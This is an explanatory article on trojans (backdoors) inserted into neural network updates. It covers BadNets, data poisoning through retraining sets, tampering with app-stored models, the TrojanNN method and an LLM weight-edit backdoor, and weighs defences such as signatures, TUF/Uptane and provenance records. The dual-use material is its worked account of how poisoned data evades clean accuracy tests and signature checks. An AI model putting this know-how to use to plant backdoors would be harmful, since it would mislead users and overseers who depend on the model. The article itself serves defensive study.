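# Trojans in neural network updates: how they are inserted, when they survive, and how they are stopped

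## What is a model update, and what does a trojan in one do?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or the kinds of traffic sign. Many classifiers run on the device that takes the picture, and their developers keep changing them after release. A common reason is distribution drift, a gradual change in the pictures reaching the device that makes an old model less accurate. A model update turns one version of the deployed model into the next. Google (2025) launched a service that delivers custom models to Android devices, saying that large downloads and updates are hard to handle.

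Anyone who can influence an update may be able to put a *trojan* in it. A trojan, also called a backdoor, is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a pattern the attacker chose, and it leaves the classifier's ordinary results unchanged. The name comes from computer security. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to an ordinary trojan on a computer, which keeps working well, so its owner notices nothing.

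### Inside a convolutional network

Most published defences against trojans are for classifiers built on convolutional neural networks, according to NIST (2025), the US standards institute. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) uses a convolutional network to read handwritten digits, and it is small enough to follow from input to output.

Each image is a 28-by-28 grid of grey values. The first layer has 16 filters, each a 5-by-5 block of numbers called weights. The layer slides each filter across the image. At each position, it multiplies the weights by the grey values beneath them, sums the products and adds a constant called the bias. A non-linear function then sets negative sums to zero. Each filter produces a 24-by-24 map with high values where the image resembles the filter's pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. An averaging step halves the width and height of each map.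 The second layer repeats the procedure with 32 filters, each applied to all 16 maps, so it can detect combinations of edges. Two fully connected layers follow, in which every unit uses every value from the previous layer. The last layer produces ten class scores, or *logits*, one per digit. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities, and the network outputs the digit with the highest probability.

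Layer i computes a_i = φ(w_i a_{i−1} + b_i), where a_{i−1} is the previous layer's output, w_i and b_i are the weights and biases, and φ is the non-linear function. A convolutional layer is the special case where most entries of w_i are zero and the rest repeat the weights of a few filters.

Training finds the weights. It needs images with correct labels and a loss function, whose value is large when the network's outputs lie far from the labels. Gradient descent usually starts from random weights and works in steps. At each step the training program takes a small batch of images, computes how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly (the gradient), and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

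θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ stands for all the weights and biases, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Gradient descent lowers the loss on whatever images and labels it is given, including any that an attacker has secretly added. The developer then measures accuracy on validation images that were not used in training.

*Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model on new data, usually with a small learning rate. According to Gu and colleagues, training from scratch often takes weeks on many graphics processors, while adapting an existing network takes a few hours on one. Fine-tuning the current version on recent pictures is therefore the obvious way for a developer to correct for drift. Some developers retrain only the fully connected layers at the end and leave the convolutional layers as they are, since the edges and shapes those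 layers detect matter in almost any image task.

### Three forms of update file

The simplest update file holds the full set of new weights, which replaces the old set. A delivery system can still save bandwidth by downloading only the parts of the model that have changed since the last release. Google's *Play for On-device AI (beta)* does this for models that developers package alongside their apps.

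A *weight delta* holds only the differences between the new and old weights, Δ = θ_new − θ_old, and the device adds them to the weights it already has. *Compressing Weight-updates for Image Artifacts Removal Neural Networks* (2019) uses weight deltas in image compression. The sender and the receiver both hold a network that removes the blemishes left by compression. The sender fine-tunes its copy on the images it is about to transmit, prunes the weight changes, rounds the remaining ones to a limited set of values, and sends them with the images. The receiver applies the changes to its own copy.

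The third form also changes the graph, which is the network's operations and the connections between them. According to Microsoft's documentation, a single ONNX file holds both the operations, such as convolution, and the constants they need, including the learned weights. An update in this form can add layers or whole branches.

Full weights and weight deltas are interchangeable for an attacker, apart from rounding, because anyone with the old version can compute one from the other. An update that includes a new graph gives the attacker more options. *Modify AI Model Architecture*, an entry in MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, covers adding a separate network to the graph to change the model's behaviour for certain inputs.

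### Trigger, target label and two measures

The pattern that activates a trojan is its *trigger*, and the output the attacker wants is the *target label*. NIST's definition also requires the trigger to be rare in normal operation, because a common trigger would hurt the model's ordinary performance and make users suspicious.

Two numbers describe a trojaned model. *Clean accuracy* is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model classifies correctly. The *attack success rate* is the share of triggered inputs, not already of the target class, that the model assigns to the target label. Write f for the model, x for an image, y for its correct label, T(x) for the image with the trigger added, and t for the target label. Then:

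- clean accuracy = Pr[f(x) = y]
- attack success rate = Pr[f(T(x)) = t, given that y ≠ t]

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the second formula without its condition. Without that condition, a perfectly accurate model with no trojan would score 10% on a test set with ten equally common classes, because it would classify the target class correctly.

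An ordinary acceptance test measures clean accuracy alone. The tester has no triggered images, because the attacker has kept the trigger secret.

### The BadNets experiments

NIST credits BadNets with the first attack of this kind on a trained classifier, though another group published a version with a fainter, blended trigger at about the same time. Gu and colleagues imagined a customer who specifies a network's architecture, hands the training to an outsider, and accepts the result if it reaches an agreed accuracy on private validation images. The outsider could easily build a trojan by adding a second network to spot the trigger and a final layer to override the answer, but the customer would notice the extra parts. So Gu and colleagues asked whether the original architecture could do both jobs with only its weights changed.

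They first trojaned networks that classify images of digits. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner, which is dark in all the original images. They picked training images at random, added copies with the trigger and a false label, and trained on the mixture, so the network also reduced its loss by giving the false labels. With the single pixel, they tried all 90 pairs of true digit and target digit. A network trained without the trojan misread 0.5% of clean digits. On the same digits, the trojaned networks' error rates ranged from 0.05 percentage points lower to 0.17 points higher. On triggered digits, they missed the target label at most 0.09% of the time. In a harder variant, the network was trained to label every triggered digit as the next digit up. The error was then 0.48% on clean images and 0.56% on triggered ones.

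Triggered copies making up 10% of the training set were enough to implant the trojan. Larger shares made the trojan more reliable but slightly reduced accuracy on clean inputs. In some runs, Gu and colleagues had to adjust the step size and batch size to get training to converge, which an attacker with access only to the data could not do.

Traffic signs were the more realistic test. The network had to find signs in road photographs and sort them into stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs, and its training set held 8,612 American images. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and pasted digitally onto the sign. The attacker's aim was for a stop sign with the trigger to come out as a speed-limit sign. Gu and colleagues obtained these results:

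| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not reported |
| Trojan, yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Trojan, bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Trojan, flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

A customer who required a score of 87% would have accepted all four networks, and the one with the flower trojan scores slightly above the honest one. The acceptance test is still of some use here, because a customer who required 90% would have rejected two of the trojaned networks. The speed-limit column also shows losses of roughly 4 to 12 points that are not visible in the overall average. The customer would have needed an honest network for comparison to notice these losses, and with only one network per trigger, it is hard to know how much of them is due to chance.

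Gu and colleagues also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The trojaned network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This test of a single sign shows that a physical trigger can work but gives little idea of how often.

A second set of trojans was designed to cause any wrong label rather than a particular one. With the yellow square as the trigger, accuracy on triggered images fell to 1.3%. The network without a trojan scored 82.0% on triggered images and 90.0% on clean ones, so the square alone accounts for about eight points of the drop and the trojan for the rest.

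The last experiment comes closest to an update. A user downloads a trojaned American network and adapts it to Swedish signs, which fall into five classes, by retraining the three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish images and leaving the convolutional layers unchanged. The resulting network scored 74.9% on clean signs and 61.6% on triggered ones. A Swedish network adapted from an American network without the trojan scored 72.7% and 70.2%. The trigger lowered accuracy by about 13 points in the first network and 2.5 in the second. Part of the trojan had survived, but it caused only a moderate loss of accuracy, compared with near-total failure in the American network.

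The trojan seems to have survived because retraining never touched the last convolutional layer of the American network, where Gu and colleagues had found three groups of neurons that became active only when the trigger was present. The same neurons responded to triggered Swedish signs. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the incoming weights of these neurons by 20 before handing the network over, accuracy fell to 45.1% on triggered Swedish signs and 68.3% on clean ones. The abstract of *BadNets* reports an average drop of 25%, which fits only this strengthened version (45.1% against the honest network's 70.2%). A factor of 100 lowered triggered accuracy to 30.8%, but it also lowered clean accuracy to 59.4%, and a user might well have rejected the model. The set-up also favoured the attacker, since a user who fine-tuned every layer would have altered the neurons that detect the trigger.

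### Three points of entry

BadNets assumes the attacker controls the entire training process. An attacker who wants to tamper with an update may control much less, and the possibilities fall into three groups.

An attacker may have access only to the retraining data. He adds or alters some of the images the developer will use to fine-tune the next version, and the developer's own training then produces the trojan. The fraction of the data he has altered is the *poison ratio*. MITRE's *Poison Training Data* notes that he does not always need to change the labels. Regular updates make this route more attractive because each round of data collection is another opportunity to tamper with the data. NIST describes real poisoning incidents involving Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Gmail's spam filter and the malware-classification service VirusTotal. In each, the attackers supplied their samples after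 release and relied on the system to keep learning. None of these incidents involved a trojan in an image classifier, and NIST considers poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires control over training.

The attacker may instead control part of the training process, such as the code, a third-party library, the settings, or the company that does the training. The developer's images can then be clean. NIST cites an attack that lowers accuracy on chosen classes by manipulating only the random numbers used during training. This is not a trojan, but it shows that control over a small part of the process can be enough to change the result.

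The remaining point of entry is the finished file. MITRE's *Poison AI Model* includes editing the weights directly and further fine-tuning someone else's trained model. An attacker at this stage doesn't need access to the developer's data or machines, and inspecting them wouldn't reveal the change. He must, however, get his version accepted in place of the real one. That may not have been hard with public models in 2017, when Gu and colleagues found that some had missing or mismatched checksums.

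Abbasi and colleagues classify attacks differently, and include those that flip bits in the memory of a running device. These attacks change the model after an update has arrived, so the update file itself can be free of tampering.

### Adversarial examples, crude poisoning and malware

An *adversarial example* is an input modified to make a model get it wrong. The model may have been trained without tampering, and the attacker has to search for a modification that works on it. With a trojan, the attacker first picks the trigger and then makes the model respond to it. The 2019 expansion of *BadNets* illustrates the difference with stickers on stop signs. Another team had searched for sticker patterns that would mislead a network trained without tampering, but every pattern that Gu, Liu and colleagues chose for their own attack worked. Both attacks alter the input when the model is used, so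 a single misread sign does not reveal which attack caused it.

Some poisoning only lowers accuracy. NIST calls this availability poisoning and notes that standard performance metrics usually expose it. Gu and colleagues discuss an earlier attack on collaborative training in which 10% poisoned data led to a 99% misclassification rate for one class. They expected any validation set to reveal the problem before the model was deployed. A trojan is harder to catch because the attacker tries to preserve the model's accuracy on clean inputs.

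Malicious code in a model file is also a different problem from a trojan in the weights. Some file formats, of which Python's pickle is the best known, can contain instructions that run as soon as a program opens the file. MITRE's *Embed Malware* warns that this code may steal data or receive commands from outside while the model still works as expected. The code harms the computer, whereas a trojan in the weights consists only of numbers and acts through the classifier's outputs. A format that permits only numbers would therefore block the malware but not the trojan, and a virus scanner would miss the trojan because it contains no code. An update file can contain both malicious code and a trojan.

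## How can a malicious update reach a deployed model, and what do signatures prevent?

An update passes through several machines and organisations before a device installs it, and an attacker can insert a trojan at any of them. For example, a car may use a classifier to read traffic signs through its camera. The developer retrains the classifier every few months and sends the new weights to the cars.

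| Step | What happens | Who could alter the update |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Cars, contractors or users supply new pictures, and someone labels them | Anyone who can submit pictures or labels |
| Training | The developer or a hired company fine-tunes the current version | Staff, the hired company, and the suppliers of any library or public model involved |
| Storage | The finished weights wait on a server or in a model repository | Staff with write access, the repository's operator, an intruder |
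| Packaging | A build system converts the weights to the device's format and bundles them with the label list and settings | Whoever controls the build system or the conversion tool |
| Transmission | A download server sends the package to the cars | The server's operator, an intruder, anyone who can intercept an unprotected connection |
| Installation | The device checks the package and replaces the old model | Someone with access to the device, or other software running on it |

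A signature protects a model only against changes made after signing. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), advises developers to sign as early as possible because an insider could alter the model between the end of training and publication. A signature made at publication would then cover the altered version.

Official guidance divides the threats similarly, and a developer can use MITRE's catalogue as a checklist for the steps above. NIST's view that poisoning is hard to carry out is less reassuring when a developer retrains a classifier on pictures from the field, because many outsiders then have a little control over training.

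### Models taken from Android apps

Many apps keep their models on the phone as ordinary files, which anyone who downloads the app can copy. For *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps*, Wei, Fan and colleagues (2025) collected 38,387 apps from two app stores, Google Play and 360 Mobile Assistant. They unpacked each app, searched it for traces of two Google machine-learning frameworks, TensorFlow and TensorFlow Lite, and tried to load every file that looked like a model. They found 89 working models in 66 apps.

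Forty of the models were image classifiers. For 11 of these, Wei and colleagues could also establish what the model did and what its output labels meant. The 11 included classifiers for traffic signs, banknotes, retinal diseases and pneumonia.

The 66 apps are about 0.2% of the sample, but this is not a reliable estimate of how common unprotected models are in apps. Wei and colleagues chose apps from image-related categories, looked for only two frameworks, and discarded any file that would not load, which would include an encrypted model. Their count does show that some published apps, including medical ones, contain unprotected models.

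A model prepared for a phone can classify pictures but cannot learn from new ones, so Wei and colleagues rebuilt each model in a trainable form, copied the weights across and checked that both versions gave the same outputs. They did not have the original training pictures, so they used the labels to decide what kind of pictures to collect. They then retrained each model on a mixture of clean and triggered pictures and converted the result back to the phone's format. The trigger was a faint pattern that hid a fixed string of text in the picture. A separate neural network computed a different pattern for each picture.

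Across the 11 models, average clean accuracy fell from 91.22% to 91.15%, and the average attack success rate was 96.38%. A BadNets-style trigger, a plain white square in the corner, did almost as well, with 90.83% clean accuracy and 95.34% attack success. DeepPayload, an earlier attack that adds operations to the model's graph, reached 83.88% success. Clean accuracy changed more in some individual models. The traffic-sign classifier gained three points, perhaps because the retraining also gave it more clean pictures to learn from. The pneumonia classifier lost almost five points, which its developer might well notice in a routine accuracy test.

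All these measurements come from a laboratory server. Wei and colleagues show that an attacker who has only the published app can make a convincing trojaned replacement for its model. They assume that the attacker can then put it in place of the original, and they did not test a way of getting it onto anyone else's phone.

The protections Wei and colleagues suggest, such as encrypting the model or its label file, mainly make the model harder to steal. This would hinder an attacker who needs a copy to work on, but it would not necessarily let the phone detect a replaced model.

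### Public model repositories

Most of the 89 models were fine-tuned versions of MobileNet V1 or V2, two small public networks. An attacker who tampers with a popular public model could therefore reach many apps without attacking them directly, if the apps' developers build on the tampered model.

Gu and colleagues examined how easily an attacker could have done this in 2017 through the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of trained image networks. It listed 39 models, each with a page that gave a download address and usually a SHA-1 hash, a short number computed from the file that changes if the file changes. The weights were usually stored on another server. An attacker could have edited the public list to point to his own model and supplied the correct hash for it. He could also have broken into the server that held the weights, or replaced the file in transit if the connection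 was unencrypted. In the last two cases the hash would not have matched, but only a user who checked it would have known.

Gu and colleagues found that users did not always check downloaded models against their published hashes. The hash for a model called Network in Network did not match the downloaded file. Its page had 49 stars and 24 comments, but no comment mentioned the mismatch. There was probably no attack. An earlier hash in the page's history did not match either, and Gu and colleagues guessed that the author had replaced the file and forgotten to update the hash. Another 22 pages gave no hash. Caffe's download script checked hashes correctly, so the weaknesses were missing hashes and people downloading files by hand without checking them. This evidence is old and comes from one repository, so it does not show what repositories are like today.

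Attackers have also spread malicious code through the AI supply chain, which is different from inserting a trojan into a model's weights. *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical*, a post by the security vendor VicOne, describes a March 2026 campaign by a group called TeamPCP. The group compromised several software packages, including LiteLLM, a library for working with language models, and stole credentials from them. VicOne does not report that the group changed any model's weights. However, an attacker could use stolen credentials to reach the server where a developer keeps weights, so this kind of attack might be a first step toward inserting a trojan.

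The defences differ too. CoSAI gives the example of an organisation that refuses all models in the pickle format, but this rule does not stop trojaned weights.

### The Unitree firmware flaw

A firmware update changes a device's built-in software and can include a new model. In February 2026, the hackers' group Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!) disclosed a flaw in the robot maker Unitree's firmware updates. According to AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), Unitree encrypts its update packages with a cipher that uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt, and that key can be derived from the robots' own software. Anyone who obtains the software can decrypt a package, change it and encrypt it again.

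The package also contains a hash, but computing a hash requires no secret, so the attacker can supply a new one. The robot cannot distinguish Unitree's firmware from anyone else's. Encryption had kept the package's contents somewhat private, but it did not prove who made the package.

According to NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, the flaw appears to affect everything Unitree offered as of 26 February 2026. Also according to NVD, nobody had publicly documented a way to insert altered firmware without the owner's knowledge at the time of release. AHA! rated the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10, for an attack that needs local access and some action by a user. AHA! did not try to notify Unitree, citing past hostility to such reports, so the advisory contains no response from the company.

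AHA! expects that an attacker with access to a robot could overwrite its whole operating system. The attacker could presumably also replace a model stored there, though neither AHA! nor NVD mentions AI models.

VicOne goes further, imagining a fleet of 50 warehouse robots in which a yellow floor marker activates a trojan. It claims that attackers could silently deliver such a model through the manufacturer's own update channel, but NVD's entry does not support the claim that delivery would be silent. VicOne also cites the flaw as a case of compromised signing infrastructure, although AHA! describes packages that lack proper signature checks and suggests adding those checks as a defence.

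None of these cases involves an update with trojaned weights in real use. The trojans were made in laboratories, and the cases that exposed weaknesses in real delivery systems involved no known trojan. Wei and colleagues knew of only one earlier attempt to trojan models taken from real apps, and that was also research. It is unclear how reassuring this is, because a trojan that works as intended doesn't affect accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a victim may notice nothing to report.

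### Hashes and digital signatures

SHA-256, a modern hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number. Changing one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. A device that has the correct hash can therefore detect any change to the file.

Hash comparison is useful against trojans because it detects a change of any size, and a trojan's alteration may be tiny. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) made the language model Phi-2 produce a chosen marker by changing about 0.0002% of its weights. On eight ordinary test prompts, the model's top prediction for the next piece of text stayed the same at every position tested. Comparing the edited file's hash with the original's would still expose the change.

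A hash check is useful only if the person checking has the correct hash, and an attacker who can replace the model file can often replace the hash published beside it. Tanveer points out that a checksum that arrives with a malicious model does not show that the model is benign.

A digital signature solves this by tying the hash to the developer. The developer keeps a private key secret and puts the matching public key on every device. Write H for the hash function and u for the update file. The developer computes a signature:

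s = Sign(private key, H(u))

The device receives some file u′ together with s, and installs u′ only if this check succeeds:

Verify(public key, H(u′), s) = true

Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but making one requires the private key. If Unitree's robots had checked signatures this way, someone who took their software apart would have found only a public key, which cannot be used to sign new firmware.

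### Old releases and stolen keys

An attacker does not always need to forge a signature, because old updates have valid ones too. The Update Framework (TUF) is an open design for secure update systems, and its *Security* describes several attacks of this kind. In a *rollback attack*, the attacker sends a device an older release that the developer signed. In a *freeze attack*, the attacker keeps sending files the device has already received, so it does not detect that newer ones exist.

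Both attacks could keep a trojan in use after the developer has released a fix. Suppose version 7 of the traffic-sign classifier contains a trojan, and the developer discovers it and releases version 8 to replace it. Version 7 still has a valid signature. A rollback would return it to cars that had already installed version 8, and a freeze would keep it on cars that had not.

TUF deals with this by having the developer sign facts about each release as well as the files. TUF's *Roles and metadata* requires four signing roles. Uptane, a standard for software updates in cars and other ground vehicles, uses the same four:

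- *Root* distributes the public keys that devices should trust for each role, and revokes them when necessary.
- *Targets* gives the hash and size of each file.
- *Snapshot* records which files the repository released together.
- *Timestamp* indicates whether anything new is available.

A device refuses signed metadata older than what it has already seen, which blocks a rollback to an earlier release. An attacker who controls the connection can still withhold a new release, but signed metadata always has an expiry date, so once it expires the device can tell that it may be missing an update.

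The rule against older versions also applies to the developer. If version 7 turns out to be bad, the developer cannot send version 6 again and has to release the old weights under a new number. An attacker can also try to exploit the rule with what is known in TUF as a fast-forward attack. He raises the recorded version numbers far above their true values, so that the device rejects the developer's next genuine update as a rollback.

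Everything so far assumes that the private keys stay secret, but TUF is designed for cases where keys are stolen. A developer can require signatures from several keys, so that a thief with only one cannot release an update. TUF also places little trust in keys kept on online servers, where theft is most likely.

Uptane adds a second repository. The Image repository holds the update files and their signed metadata. The Director repository consults an inventory of vehicles and signs metadata on demand for the files that a vehicle should install. Uptane assumes that an attacker may take over either repository, but not both, and steal the keys stored on it.

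Uptane allows weight deltas, and its signed metadata then covers both the delta and the method for applying it. But a genuine delta will produce the wrong model if someone has tampered with the weights already on the device. The device can guard against this by hashing the weights after applying the delta and comparing the result with a signed hash of the complete new version.

### Signing a model made of several files

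A model usually consists of more than its weights. For example, Wei and colleagues often found the class names in a separate text file. Swapping two lines in such a file would change "stop" to "speed limit" for every driver, and a signature on the weights alone would not detect it.

Current model-signing practice uses one signature to cover all of a model's files. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a tool for this in April 2025 from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body. Two months later, *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) set out the file format. The signing program hashes every file in the model, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list. The signature goes in a separate file, so the developer does not have to alter or repackage the model.

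A device checks the signature first, then recomputes the hashes of the files it holds and compares them with the list. CoSAI recommends doing this after download and again just before the program loads the model into memory, which leaves less time for tampering between the last check and loading. Neither check can detect bits that an attacker flips in memory after the model is loaded.

The format accepts several kinds of key, including an organisation's existing certificates, short-lived certificates issued through a service called Sigstore, and certificates that signers issue to themselves. An attacker can use a self-issued certificate to produce a valid signature, so the device must check who signed the update as well as whether the signature is valid. CoSAI therefore puts the identity check first, so that users decide which signers to trust before relying on anything they have signed.

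NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue this way since March 2025. CoSAI calls NGC the first major model hub to do so.

CoSAI sometimes overstates what signing achieves. It says signing completely eliminates the risk of a malicious distributor altering a model, but this is true only for users who check signatures against the right identity. It also suggests that signing makes developers immune to claims of negligence, although a developer can sign a carelessly trained model. It does acknowledge that a signature doesn't guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, because these depend on the training and the data.

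### An altered file and a poisoned file

These protections have limits. Suppose the developer of the traffic-sign classifier follows all the advice above, so the update system uses Uptane, the developer signs a list of hashes, and every car checks both before installing anything.

Suppose an attacker breaks into the download server after the developer has signed version 8. He replaces the weights with a trojaned copy that labels stop signs as speed-limit signs whenever they carry a yellow sticker. A car downloads the copy, computes its hash, and rejects the update because the hash differs from the one on the signed list. If the attacker changed the list to match, the developer's signature on it would no longer be valid, and the car would not accept a signature made with his own key. He cannot get the car to accept the trojaned weights through the download server unless he steals enough of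 the developer's keys.

Now suppose the attacker acts earlier. Some of the developer's training pictures come from an outside contractor, and the attacker adds pictures of stop signs with yellow stickers, labelled "speed limit". The developer fine-tunes version 8 on the whole collection, which puts the trojan into the weights. Accuracy on clean validation pictures is normal, so the developer approves, hashes and signs the model. Every hash matches and the signature is genuine, so the car installs the model with the trojan in it.

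The checks have worked correctly here, since the weights in the car are exactly the ones the developer meant to send. Uptane explicitly excludes this situation from its scope, along with malware inside a trusted package and attacks on the system that builds the package. It suggests that developers also use tools that cover the earlier steps.

A file altered on the developer's own server after training but before signing would also pass the signature check. This is easier to prevent. If the training system signs the weights as soon as training ends, the release system can detect the alteration by comparing hashes before it adds the final signature.

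### Provenance records

The tools that cover the earlier steps produce *provenance records*, which are signed statements of how someone made a model. In CoSAI's general form, identity A attests that process P produced model X from inputs I. For the traffic-sign classifier, the inputs would include the previous version of the weights, the training code and a hash of the picture collection. CoSAI also allows signed statements about a model's properties, such as its score on a particular test.

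How much a provenance record helps against poisoned data depends on when the poisoning happened. If the attacker changed pictures after the developer had approved and hashed the collection, the hash in the training record will differ from the approved one, and the developer can stop the release. If the pictures were already poisoned when they arrived, the hashes will match. The record is still accurate, as is a signed statement that the model scored 90% on clean pictures, but neither reveals the poisoning. A user can also check the record against a policy, such as rejecting any model trained on a source outside an approved list, but this helps only if the poisoned source is not on the list.

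The signed statements can also be false. CoSAI's scheme has users decide which signers to trust, and withdraw that trust from anyone they later catch in a lie, rather than independently verify what each signer attests. A developer who wants stronger assurance about a hired training company can have someone repeat the training and compare the results. If an update contains a trojan, the lie or the poisoned picture may be discovered only after the update has reached the cars.

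Provenance records are more useful once the developer knows that the contractor's pictures were bad, because the records show which versions were trained on those pictures and which later versions started from those versions' weights. Without such records, the developer would have to treat every recent version as suspect.

Much of this is still only planned. The OMS format of June 2025 can hold extra information, but Maruseac and colleagues listed training-data sources among the details still to be added. In September 2025, CoSAI described support for signed provenance statements as a goal for future releases of the OpenSSF tool.

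## How does poisoned retraining data put a trojan into an update?

In the last example, a contractor's mislabelled stop signs put a trojan into version 8 of a traffic-sign classifier, even though the developer fine-tuned it in the ordinary way. The training program added the trojan because that was the easiest way to lower the loss.

### The mixed loss

Fine-tuning lowers the average loss over all N pictures in the update set. If an attacker has altered K of them, that average is a weighted sum of two smaller averages, one over the altered pictures and one over the rest. The weight on the altered pictures is K/N, which is the poison ratio. Calling it a gives:

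L = a·L_poison + (1 − a)·L_clean

L_poison is low when the network gives the altered pictures the attacker's label, and L_clean is low when it gives the other pictures their correct labels. The gradient splits in the same way, so each training step combines a push toward the trojan with a push toward ordinary accuracy, although the developer's program computes only the total.

The two terms don't conflict, because no picture has to receive two labels. A stop sign is labelled "speed limit" if it has a yellow sticker and "stop" if it doesn't, so a network that can detect the sticker can make both terms small. This requires only one extra feature, and in BadNets, Gu and colleagues found neurons that had learned it. The terms would conflict if yellow stickers were common in ordinary pictures, or if the trigger were too faint for the network to detect.

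A clean test set measures only how well the network does on the L_clean term, so a network with a trojan can score the same as one without.

### An update set of 10,000 pictures

Suppose the update set has ten classes of sign with 1,000 pictures each. The attacker takes 1,000 pictures, spread evenly over the nine classes other than "speed limit", adds a yellow sticker to each and relabels them all "speed limit", so the poison ratio is 0.1. The loss on one picture is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to that picture's label in the update set.

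To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the current version gives every picture a probability of 95.5% for its true class and 0.5% for each of the other nine, and ignores stickers. A clean picture then has a loss of −ln 0.955 = 0.046, and an altered one has a loss of −ln 0.005 = 5.30. The total is:

L = 0.1 × 5.30 + 0.9 × 0.046 = 0.57

The altered tenth of the pictures accounts for about 93% of the loss, so it dominates the first training steps.

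The network could lower this loss by making "speed limit" more likely for every picture, but that would soon raise the loss on the clean ones. One picture in nine from each of the other classes now has the label "speed limit", and a network that ignored the sticker could not tell which ones without memorising individual pictures. Unless it did so, it could not get the total loss below about 0.31.

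Now suppose a unit near the end of the network outputs 1 when the sticker is present and 0 otherwise. A weight v from this unit to the "speed limit" logit raises that logit by v on altered pictures and does nothing on clean ones. Raising v lowers L_poison and leaves L_clean unchanged, so gradient descent keeps raising it. At v = 10, an altered picture gets a 99.1% probability of "speed limit" and has a loss of 0.009. The total is then:

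L = 0.1 × 0.009 + 0.9 × 0.046 = 0.042

A real network has to form such a unit during training, probably from filters that already respond weakly to yellow patches or square edges.

The developer tests both versions on 2,000 new clean pictures, 200 per class. In this idealised case, both have a clean accuracy of 100%. The attacker then adds the sticker to the 1,800 test pictures that do not show speed-limit signs. The old version labels them all correctly, an attack success rate of 0%, while the new version labels them all "speed limit" (100%). Real results are less clear-cut, as the BadNets traffic-sign networks showed.

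A higher poison ratio trains the network more strongly toward the trojan. If there were 10 altered pictures instead of 1,000, they would contribute about a tenth of the starting loss, and a training batch of 100 pictures would include one only about every tenth step. The network might still learn the trigger, but it would need more steps, and fine-tuning is usually short. The drawback of a high ratio is that it leaves fewer correctly labelled pictures. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) notes that higher poison ratios make insertion succeed more often but do not always make the trojan last longer under later updates.

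An attacker who runs the training can choose the weight on each term directly, regardless of how many pictures are altered. *Inject Once Survive Later* (2026) describes such an attack on a robot-control model.

### Patches, blended patterns and warping

A visible patch replaces a small area of the picture. *HAMLOCK* (2025) gives the usual formula:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·δ

Here x is the original picture, δ is the trigger pattern, and m is a mask that equals 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. A patch suits a convolutional network because a few filters can detect it and the rest of the picture stays the same. It also works as a physical sticker, although Abbasi and colleagues note that physical triggers are sensitive to placement, viewpoint and image quality. But a person checking the training pictures can see the patch.

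A blended trigger uses the same formula but sets m to a small fraction, such as 0.1, across the whole picture, so the pattern becomes a faint overlay. A person may miss it, but the network also gets a weaker signal at each point and must combine evidence from many places. According to Abbasi and colleagues, fainter triggers are often more fragile under physical changes and heavy augmentation, the random cropping and recolouring that many developers apply during training.

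Warping adds no pattern at all. The WaNet attack shifts each part of the picture slightly, along a smooth field of displacements w:

x′(p) = x(p + w(p))

where p is a position in the picture. The result looks like the original with slightly bent lines. There is no patch to find, and the change affects features across many layers of the network. The attacker usually has to alter the digital picture after the camera has taken it, since he cannot easily bend a real street scene in the same way. A blended overlay has much the same problem. For the traffic-sign classifier, the sticker is therefore the most practical trigger, even though it is the easiest to see. More visible triggers also tend to last longer under later updates.

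### TrojanNN

An attacker who has only the finished model lacks the clean pictures that the developer has for the L_clean term, and retraining on triggered pictures alone could damage the model's ordinary accuracy. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can make substitutes for the missing pictures from the model itself. The attack, known as TrojanNN, has three stages.

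The attacker first chooses the trigger's shape and position, and a middle-layer neuron with large incoming weights. The attacker then keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent to adjust the pixels inside the shape until the neuron responds strongly. In a face-recognition model, this raised one neuron's output from 0 to 107.

The attacker then builds a substitute picture for each class, which here is a person. He starts with an average of many public face photographs and adjusts the pixels until the model assigns the picture to that person with high confidence. The result usually looks nothing like the person, but it works as a training example.

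Finally, he retrains the layers after the chosen neuron. Each substitute picture appears once without the trigger, under its own label, and once with the trigger, under the target label. This is the mixed loss with a = 0.5.

Liu and colleagues tried the attack on five models. Four were classifiers, with these results:

| Model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success, original data | Attack success, outside data |
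|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face recognition | 78.0% | 75.4% | 95.5% | 100% |
| Speech recognition | 99% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Age estimation | 55.8% | 55.6% | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence attitude | 79.0% | 75.5% | 90.8% | 88.6% |

The fifth model steered a car in a simulator. Its error stayed at 0.018 on ordinary scenes but rose to 0.393 when a particular billboard stood beside the road, and the car drove off the track.

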